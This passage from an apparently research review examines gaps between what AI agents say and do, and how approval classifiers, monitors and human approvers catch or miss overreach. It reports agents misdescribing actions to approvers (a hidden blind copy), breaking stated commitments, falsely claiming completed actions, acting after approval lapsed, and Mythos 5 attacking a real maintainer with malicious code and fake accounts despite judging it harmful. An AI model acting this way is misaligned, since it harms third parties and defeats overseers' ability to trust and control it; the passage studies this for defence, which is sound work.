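If the decision line gives the true rate for Haiku, about 97% of the contradictions the parser reported were false. An operator who penalised agents based on this parser would mostly punish agents that had done what they said. Agents that write less would also score better, since the parser is less likely to misread a description that mentions no alternatives. That would discourage the full descriptions a classifier needs. One model might also score worse than another only because it discusses more options before choosing.

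The remedy is for the agent to state its decision in a form that a program can read directly, such as a canonical call, although a phrase like "names removed" would still need interpreting.

The low rates in the poker experiment may also be partly due to timing. The model wrote its action a few lines below its stated decision, and recent text strongly influences what a model does next. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning about which way to move in a maze and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The preferred move switched every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. When an agent describes a plan and then works for an hour, the description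 is no longer just above its next call and may influence it less.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

The main measurement by Okcu and colleagues concerns something other than statements. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, over 200 attempts with 3,194 moves. They trained small programs called probes to read the model's apparent beliefs about its position from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap R is the value lost by the chosen move a, compared with the best move under those beliefs:

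R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)],

where g(a) is the inferred value of the position that the move leads to, and E averages over where the model appears to believe it is.

R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. This is weak evidence about honesty, because probes estimated the model's beliefs and the model never stated them. The evidence about statements consists of three illustrative cases, which can't establish how often the model's statements and moves differ. In each case, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a direction was blocked but moved into the wall anyway.

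Reasoning first doesn't reliably make models' actions match their words either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which values should guide their advice in everyday dilemmas, then checked their advice for those values. Writing out reasoning first lowered the match in three of four models and raised it slightly in Gemini-3-Flash. Because the advice was free text, another language model had to identify the values in it. That model agreed only moderately well with human readers, so these scores carry some of the same risk as Wang's parser.

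### Commitments under pressure

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. They ran 96 test items from 12 regulated fields on three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), using four set-ups and five repetitions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

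Each run had three turns. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then faced a multiple-choice situation, often with an urgent deadline, pressure from a manager, or somebody arguing that the rule was illegitimate. Finally, it received a challenge to its choice. A separate model scored the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final choice complied with the rules.

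Every agent scored 4 or 5 for commitment in every run. In the standard set-up, GLM still broke the rule in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Since all the agents had professed strong commitment, the say-do gap here equals the rate of rule-breaking. The answers to the opening question didn't help predict which runs would end in a violation. A classifier that asked agents whether they intended to follow the rules would have the same problem, because agents that later broke them would also answer "yes".

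The commitments were also general. An agent that promises to follow policy and later picks a forbidden option has broken its promise, but it hasn't misdescribed a particular action.

Replacing GLM with Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, although the agent kept the same instructions and memories and professed much the same commitment. If an operator keeps records of how reliable each agent has been, a good record may therefore no longer apply when the model behind the agent changes.

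### Cooperation by the wrong name

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific kind of promise using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10.

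The experimenters told two copies of a model how an earlier round had gone, let each send an apology, and showed both copies the messages before they chose again. Across 8,640 games, the link between apology and action depended heavily on the model. After apologising for defecting while the other copy cooperated, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for Mistral Large 3. An apology isn't always a promise to cooperate, so these figures don't strictly measure the gap between what a model says it will do and what it does.

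Option A meant defecting and option B meant cooperating. In one game, a copy of Claude proposed that both players "cooperate with OptionA", the other copy agreed, and both then chose A. They chose the option they had announced, but they had mislabeled it as cooperation. A program that compared the announced letter with the chosen one would have found a match, while a classifier that approved messages proposing cooperation would have approved a plan to defect.

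In another game, Claude proposed option B and then chose A. The other copy had proposed A, so Claude may have switched to agree with it. Ufeoshi and colleagues present these exchanges as illustrations and warn against inferring from them how common such mismatches are.

### Promises that no tool can keep

Some promises are false as soon as an agent makes them, because it has no way to carry them out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that have no scheduler and run only when the user writes. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open-weight models that are small by current standards (8 to 14 billion parameters).

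When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of replies failed. In 37.2% of all replies the model promised something it couldn't do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". An automated checker labeled the replies, but it sometimes mistook an honest refusal for a promise. Tang and colleagues compared its labels with human ones and calculated that the true failure rate was at least 31.5%.

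OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, and it never falsely claimed to have completed an action in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. Mostly it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged all the replies, including its own.

Adding a scheduler cut the small models' failures to 14.8%. Excluding replies that asked the user for more details, the models still failed to call a tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. Telling the models when they would run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but had no effect when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite the replies that the checker flagged reduced failures more in both settings, although the rewritten replies withdrew the promise instead of setting the reminder.

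These failures look more like carelessness than deliberate misdescription, since the models had little information about their own situation, but they could still mislead a classifier. Suppose an agent asks to send the customer file and says it will delete the exported copy tomorrow, when it won't be running. If the classifier approves the request because of the promised deletion, it has relied on a false claim. The classifier could avoid this by checking the request against a list of the agent's tools and finding none that would carry out the deletion.

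### The Mythos 5 replays

The most serious conflict between a model's words and its conduct came to light in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment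 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulator. During long tasks, the software around an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

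With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but it showed more signs of suspecting that its behaviour was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. As with the poker parser, part of the measured gap depends on how the experimenter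 obtains the statement.

In the replays, Mythos 5 gave a judgment in one conversation and acted against it in another. This also differs from breaking a promise, since the model hadn't said it would leave the maintainer alone. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the model may never have raised the question that it answered correctly when somebody else asked. That is a fair argument for requiring agents to ask that question before they act.

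In a larger set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. So the original incident wasn't a one-off. Comparing the models is harder, because Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models more often recognised the exercise as an alignment test.

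### When the classifier is the same model

An operator might use one model as both agent and classifier, perhaps because it is the strongest model available. In the replays, a copy of Mythos 5 that had the facts could often recognise the attack as harmful when asked directly, even though another copy with the same facts carried it out. If a gateway had held back the malicious code until the questioned copy approved it, many of the attacks would probably have failed. The gateway has to enforce that copy's answer, though, because the same information in the agent's own summary hardly affected what the agent did.

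The classifier would also need the right facts, and in the replays the researchers supplied them. The original summary described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", which Järviniemi and colleagues replaced with neutral wording before the replays. A classifier that relied on the original summary would have had false information about the most important fact, whether the target was a real person.

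A classifier built on the same model as the agent can also make the same mistakes. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he or she must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, although they had no access to the training data. A classifier built on Mythos 5 could easily accept the agent's argument because it would have produced the same one. Using a different model helps only partly, since every model in that comparison gave some invalid arguments.

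It probably matters more that the classifier doesn't inherit the agent's transcript. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of its attack, it answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, even with all 16 additions in its summary. A fresh copy has no half-finished attack to justify, but it also has only the information in its request.

### What nobody has rewarded

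The experiments differ in how much time the agent had to change its plan, what prompted it to do so, and whether it could gain by giving a false account.

| Experiment | Time between statement and act | Pressure | Gain from misdescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | None; both are in one reply | Chips at stake | None |
| Grid world | None; separate questions about the same position | None | None |
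| Regulated fields | Two turns | Deadlines, managers, attacks on the rule | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | One prompt | The other player may defect | A lower penalty if the other player cooperates |
| Reminders and callbacks | Hours or days, if the act ever comes | A user's request | None |
| Mythos 5 replays | Up to 50 turns, in a separate conversation | A hard, unfinished task | None; the answer decided nothing |

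The experiments can't establish that delay and pressure widen the gap. The poker players had little of either and Mythos 5 had plenty of both, but the experiments also used different models and counted different things as statements. A test would have to vary the delay or the pressure while keeping everything else the same.

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment gave an agent something to gain from a false account. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Shi and colleagues in which leading models broke public promises out of self-interest. But players in a game cannot forbid each other's moves. An agent has a more direct reason to distort its description when a classifier can block the action.

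No published experiment appears to reward an agent for getting a favourable ruling on a false description of its action, although the field is moving fast and one may exist. The nearest is *The Agent Knew* (2026), which describes agents that exceed their authority and then ask for permission as if they hadn't yet acted. If the approver refuses, the agent reports that it couldn't complete the action, although it already has. The request is false, but it can't help the agent carry out the action, which is already complete.

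A direct test would be fairly easy to build. The experimenter could create customer files, some with columns that identify people, and reward an agent for each file it delivers with a classifier's approval. Other agents would earn the same reward whatever the classifier decided. Comparing the two groups would show whether agents give less complete descriptions when their reward depends on approval. The experimenter could then vary the chance of detection and the penalty, and compare free-text requests with forms. Logging which columns each agent read would help distinguish deliberate omissions from careless ones.

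## Experiments on judging by description or by the actual call

Other experiments have tested approvers. Researchers showed them an agent's description of an action and counted how often they approved it, then showed the same approvers or different ones the tool call itself or a record of the steps behind it.

### The hidden blind copy

Agent Step-Up's gateway shows the approver a card generated from the canonical call. To test whether the card helps, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers, a job that some products, including Claude Code, already give to a model. Each model judged 34 requests. In 23, the agent was about to do something the user hadn't asked for. The other 11 were near misses, which looked odd but matched what the user had asked for, such as a large payment the user had ordered.

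The models always saw the user's original request, along with either the agent's own description of the action, the card, or the card with the agent's description in a box marked as untrusted. Each model judged every version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

In one case, the user asked the agent to e-mail a report to their boss. The agent prepared the e-mail but added a blind copy to an outside address, and its description mentioned only the boss. In the main round of the experiment, all 15 models approved the e-mail when they read the description, and all 15 refused it when they read the card, whose title listed both recipients. One model approved the e-mail after reading the description because the action matched the user's request "exactly", but refused it after reading the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

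Across all 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they read the description and 98% when they read the card. What the approver saw mattered more than which model it was, since the worst model refused 90% from the card and the best refused 52% from the description.

The low figure is weak evidence about how gullible the models are. A description that omits the blind copy is identical to what an honest agent would write for an ordinary e-mail. In the notation used earlier, if one description d fits both a permitted and a forbidden action, the classifier returns the same ruling R(d) for both and must be wrong about one of them. In the experiment, some harmful requests had word-for-word the same descriptions as harmless ones. When the agent's text contained the evidence, as with disguised web addresses, the models caught 96% of the harmful requests from the description alone. The 30%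 average would therefore have been different with a different mix of requests.

The card was least effective on requests in which the agent had replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one. The models refused 88% of these requests.

### Harmless requests that the models refused

No model refused a near miss when it read the agent's description. When the models read the card, they refused 16% of near misses, with individual models ranging from zero to 39%.

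Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. Where the body of an e-mail or an uploaded report should have been, Kodathala and colleagues had put placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 were for the sensible reason that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw might also have helped the models refuse harmful requests, but not by much. Even if every refusal of a harmful request that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the card's catch rate would still be 92%.

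Eleven near misses are too few to predict how often a model would obstruct ordinary work. Real e-mails contain unfinished sentences and strange file names, and a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to.

The card also shows only what is in the call, so it wouldn't help with the undisclosed column in the customer file. Users of coding agents already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

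### What made no difference

Removing the agent's description from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any language model, so a misleading explanation did little harm when the models could also see the call.

Kodathala and colleagues programmed a simulated approver to believe the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. In 609 tests built from AgentDojo tasks, the approver let the harmful action through 54% of the time when it saw the description, with or without the card, and 5% of the time when it saw only the card. The simulation shows what would happen if people trusted the agent's words over the card, but not whether they do.

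Approving on a separate phone gave the same result as approving on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. This was to be expected, because a phone would help if someone tampered with the computer's display, and none of the tests did that.

Limiting how often an agent could ask for approval helped only partly. A simulated approver with an assumed rate of oversights eventually approved a harmful request in every session without limits and in 45% to 60% of sessions with them.

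The option to approve similar calls in future had mixed effects. For the approver that read the main fields of the card, it cut one kind of attack from 20% to zero. For an approver that accepted 30% of cards without reading them, it raised the same attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval then covered several calls. Kodathala and colleagues chose these error rates, so the results can't show whether the option would help real users.

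### When every step is permitted

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people. In their central example, an agent is reconciling invoices from suppliers, and its user has told it to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note among the documents misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows to a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

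The user has allowed the agent to send e-mail, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who checks only this call will find nothing wrong, even if the card is accurate. The call breaks the user's instruction because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence. For the invoices,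 it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The volunteer still had to decide whether that was forbidden.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
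| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the effect of each individual step is less certain. Volunteers given the combined consequence approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, while those given the log approved 39 of 120. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues put the improvement at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the combined consequence may therefore have made no difference to approvals. Volunteers who had it did decide about five seconds faster and answer more questions about the situation correctly.

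The improvement from showing exact arguments instead of a short description is also uncertain. It rests on a difference of 14 decisions out of 120. Even a simple calculation treating every decision as independent gives a 95% interval from about 24 points better to 1 point worse, and decisions by the same person aren't independent.

Exact arguments seem to have helped these volunteers much less than the card helped the language models, but the two tests differ in important ways. The models could read the user's request, but the volunteers given the short description or the exact arguments could not. Also, in two thirds of the unsafe requests in the human study, as in the invoice case, the call alone doesn't contain the evidence.

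Hossain and colleagues also looked at particular kinds of violation, but the groups were small. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined consequence. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, but 30 decisions per screen are too few to tell.

Legitimate approvals fell modestly with the fuller screens, from 110 of 120 to 103 of 120. This fall would matter more in practice, where most requests are legitimate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and that people approve at the rates in the table. Compared with people shown the short description, those shown the combined consequence would refuse about 31 more unsafe requests and about 580 more legitimate ones. The real rates would probably differ, because people who almost never see an unsafe request tend to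 stop looking for one.

### A monitor that remembers where files came from

In the study, the statements of combined consequences were correct because the researchers had prepared them. A working system needs a program to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built an execution monitor that records each tool call and keeps track of the sources of every file. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives the new file all of their sources:

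L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the set of sources behind z. The monitor does this even if the agent copied nothing from some of the inputs, so it never silently loses track of a sensitive one. A file of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows, however, so the monitor has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it read. It then compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It answers "unknown" when part of the history is missing.

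The researchers gave the monitor 120 forbidden requests and 120 similar permitted ones. It flagged 107 (89.2%) of the forbidden requests, missed seven, and answered "unknown" for six. Among the permitted requests, it raised five false alarms and answered "unknown" twice. It found 95% of the violations visible in a single call and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. The 86% fell to 60% without the records of where files came from, and to 20% without any memory of earlier steps.

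In a separate test, the monitor blocked every action it labelled a violation or unknown. Runs with an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both agents ran on small open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would work against a stronger agent trying to evade it. An attack that the researchers adapted to the monitor cut its detection of multi-step violations to 75%. When part of the log was missing, the monitor detected 64% of them, and agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks because it blocked so many actions it had labelled unknown.

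The 120 forbidden requests were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than 120 separate scenarios would be. It is also unclear whether the monitor would catch the earlier pair of requests, one for a sales file and one for the list that matches its customer numbers to names. It could do so only if its instructions restricted what one recipient can hold in total.

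A monitor's mistakes could also mislead the person who reads its statements. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice when a statement is wrong, but they suggest doing so.

### People who approve what they understand

People sometimes approve an action outside the task even when it is accurately described to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action accurately in plain language.

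People who decided on each action separately approved 40% of the seven. In another group, a language model screened the actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven, and the participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants could have forbidden whole categories, but 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask, and they approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it asked about.

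Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The accounts were also imaginary, so nothing real was at stake. Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable. Even so, the second group's results show that when a person makes the final decision, an action can go ahead even after a classifier correctly identifies it as outside the task.

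### When the facts change after the check

Even a well-informed approval can be wrong by the time the agent acts, for example if a colleague has since added dates of birth to the customer database. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark of this problem for AI agents. It contains 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

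Three remedies were tested on an agent running GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. Rewording the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. A program that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. Merging two calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies together, the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that difference is about three runs and could easily be due to chance.

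The shorter gap is the more convincing result, because if changes arrive at random, a gap one twentieth as long has roughly one twentieth of the risk. But the benchmark measures the gap between two calls by the same agent. If an agent waits an hour after a classifier's decision, that gap is much longer, and merging the agent's calls wouldn't shorten it.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, later found the problem in all ten open-source web-browsing agents they tested on nine web pages they had built and five real websites. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents bought it anyway. Three agents that identified buttons by name instead of by position coped when the layout changed, but still failed when a price changed.

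Jiang and colleagues then tested two remedies on one of the agents. Adding a warning to its instructions to watch for changes made no measurable difference. A program that checked the page just before each action prevented the failure in all 14 cases, each run ten times. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the action, compared with around ten seconds of planning. The designers of the defence chose the tests that produced this perfect score. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found this to be common, and the trials of Agent Step-Up and of the monitor for multi-step violations have the same weakness.

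Approvals can also lapse while an agent is working. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) told agents that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it held. He then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through the task. When the agents weren't notified of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in one run and Sonnet in none. In more than half of the cases, the agents couldn't have discovered the lapse without a notice, so the results aren't strong evidence of disobedience. When the agents had a tool for checking the status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the lapse in 34 of 36 runs and made the unauthorised change in two. Sonnet used it in 12 and made the change in 22.

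Checking again just before the action can also block safe actions. Jiang and colleagues warn that a refreshed advertisement could halt their agent needlessly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem on a database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They made a change just before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record.

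A program that checked the conditions and then wrote to the database as a separate step failed every time the change was harmful. This was a worst case, because the researchers placed each change exactly between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random, the same program made an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts.

Checks built into the write itself stopped all of these harmful changes. One compared version numbers and also blocked 80% of the harmless changes, because almost any edit produced a new version. Another checked only the conditions that made the operation safe, and it blocked no harmless changes. For the customer file, the first is like comparing a digest of the whole file, and the second is like checking that no column identifies a customer. The narrower check protects only against dangers that somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five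 unlisted dangers, such as an expired approval, and it missed all five.

No unsafe writes got through when the software recorded which version the agent had read, but 4.9% of decisions led to one when the agent reported the version number itself. Most of the errors came from Phi-4-mini, a small model. In 44% of its proposals, it gave a different number from the one it had seen. The two other models usually copied the number correctly.

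After a refusal, agents that learned only that the version had changed, and could look up only a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When the refusal message gave the current state and named the condition that had failed, they did so 1.6% of the time.

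## Evidence from deployed systems

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had probably stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second language model decides whether the agent's actions may run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the documentation page *Permission modes*.

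### A classifier that doesn't read explanations

The agent can read files and edit most files in its project without review. Claude Code automatically submits almost every other action to the classifier before running it, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The agent therefore can't avoid scrutiny by not asking for approval, as Givati's taxpayers could.

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the tool results and the agent's other writing, including the short descriptions attached to its calls. Anthropic says it removes the writing because an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier or that the thing it wants to delete is definitely its own. Removing the tool results helps protect the classifier from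 instructions that outsiders plant in web pages or files.

In the notation used earlier, auto mode's classifier returns R(u, a) instead of R(d), where u is what the user wrote and a is the proposed call. Rewording a request doesn't help the agent, because the classifier never reads the wording. The agent can still try a different call, but after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is nobody to ask, as may happen in an unattended run, the refused action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

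Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it read the agent's messages and the tools' results as well, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse, or which of the two additions caused the decline. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

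The agent's words can still reach the classifier when the agent delegates part of its task to another agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's messages, so whatever the second agent does can look fully authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's request.

### How often auto mode is wrong

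The classifier starts with a quick check, which answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the quick check objects, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the full process:

| Test | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
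| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. Either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The full process missed about nine of them, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The harmless calls came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from that of other users.

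Reasoning about the flagged calls removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. That looks like a poor tradeoff if a missed action can destroy data and a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic argues that many users would otherwise have no check at all. It reports that users had turned off permission prompts from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

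In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified what the call would do but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the code's history, the classifier might identify the danger but treat the request as permission. Giving the classifier the exact call doesn't solve this problem, which also arises with "names removed" in the customer-file example.

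The current rules are stricter about consent. Under Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent will overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one, so permission to send a file once doesn't cover sending it every morning. A user can also set limits, such as "don't push", but the classifier rereads these from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

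### Compared with people, and on harder requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting a real project might do better, since the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, but the difference between the testers and auto mode is very large.

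Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode a much harder test in April. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not, and judged whether each of the 253 changes the agent tried to make was safe. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe changes. More than a third of the 253 changes were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 changes the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and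 blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic used actions from ordinary sessions. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. But an agent that asks for rulings would tend to ask about these doubtful cases, so the 81.0% is a reason for caution about relying on such a classifier to settle them.

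### What the agent can no longer explain

If a user tells Claude Code to send a contractor the customer file with names removed, the classifier would receive the request, the command that deleted the names column, and the call that sends the e-mail. It wouldn't receive the remaining columns, which appear only in tool results. It might block the e-mail anyway, since the default rules prohibit sending sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that recipient. But it would then have the same reason to block a file that contained no sensitive details.

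An honest agent cannot disclose the problem to the classifier. If it noticed the e-mail addresses and wrote that the file still contained them, Claude Code would remove that sentence, along with any excuses, from the classifier's input. If the user replied "that's fine", the classifier would receive the reply without the remark that prompted it.

The classifier also can't determine where the agent got a value. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this, because the user never named that job and it might belong to somebody else. Even if the agent had confirmed who owned the job, auto mode would have to respond in much the same way, unless the user's words or the earlier calls showed the owner.

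Anthropic's remedy is to have software gather the missing facts. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after it added such facts and clearer rules about handling data. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from patching known cases.

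Operators can give the classifier additional facts by attaching notes to a tool's results. A note could list the customer file's column headings, which a gateway could also add to a request.

A classifier could also accept an agent's admissions as evidence and ignore its reassurances. The agent couldn't then gain approval by offering reassurances, but if training rewarded it for getting approvals, it would learn to stop admitting things.

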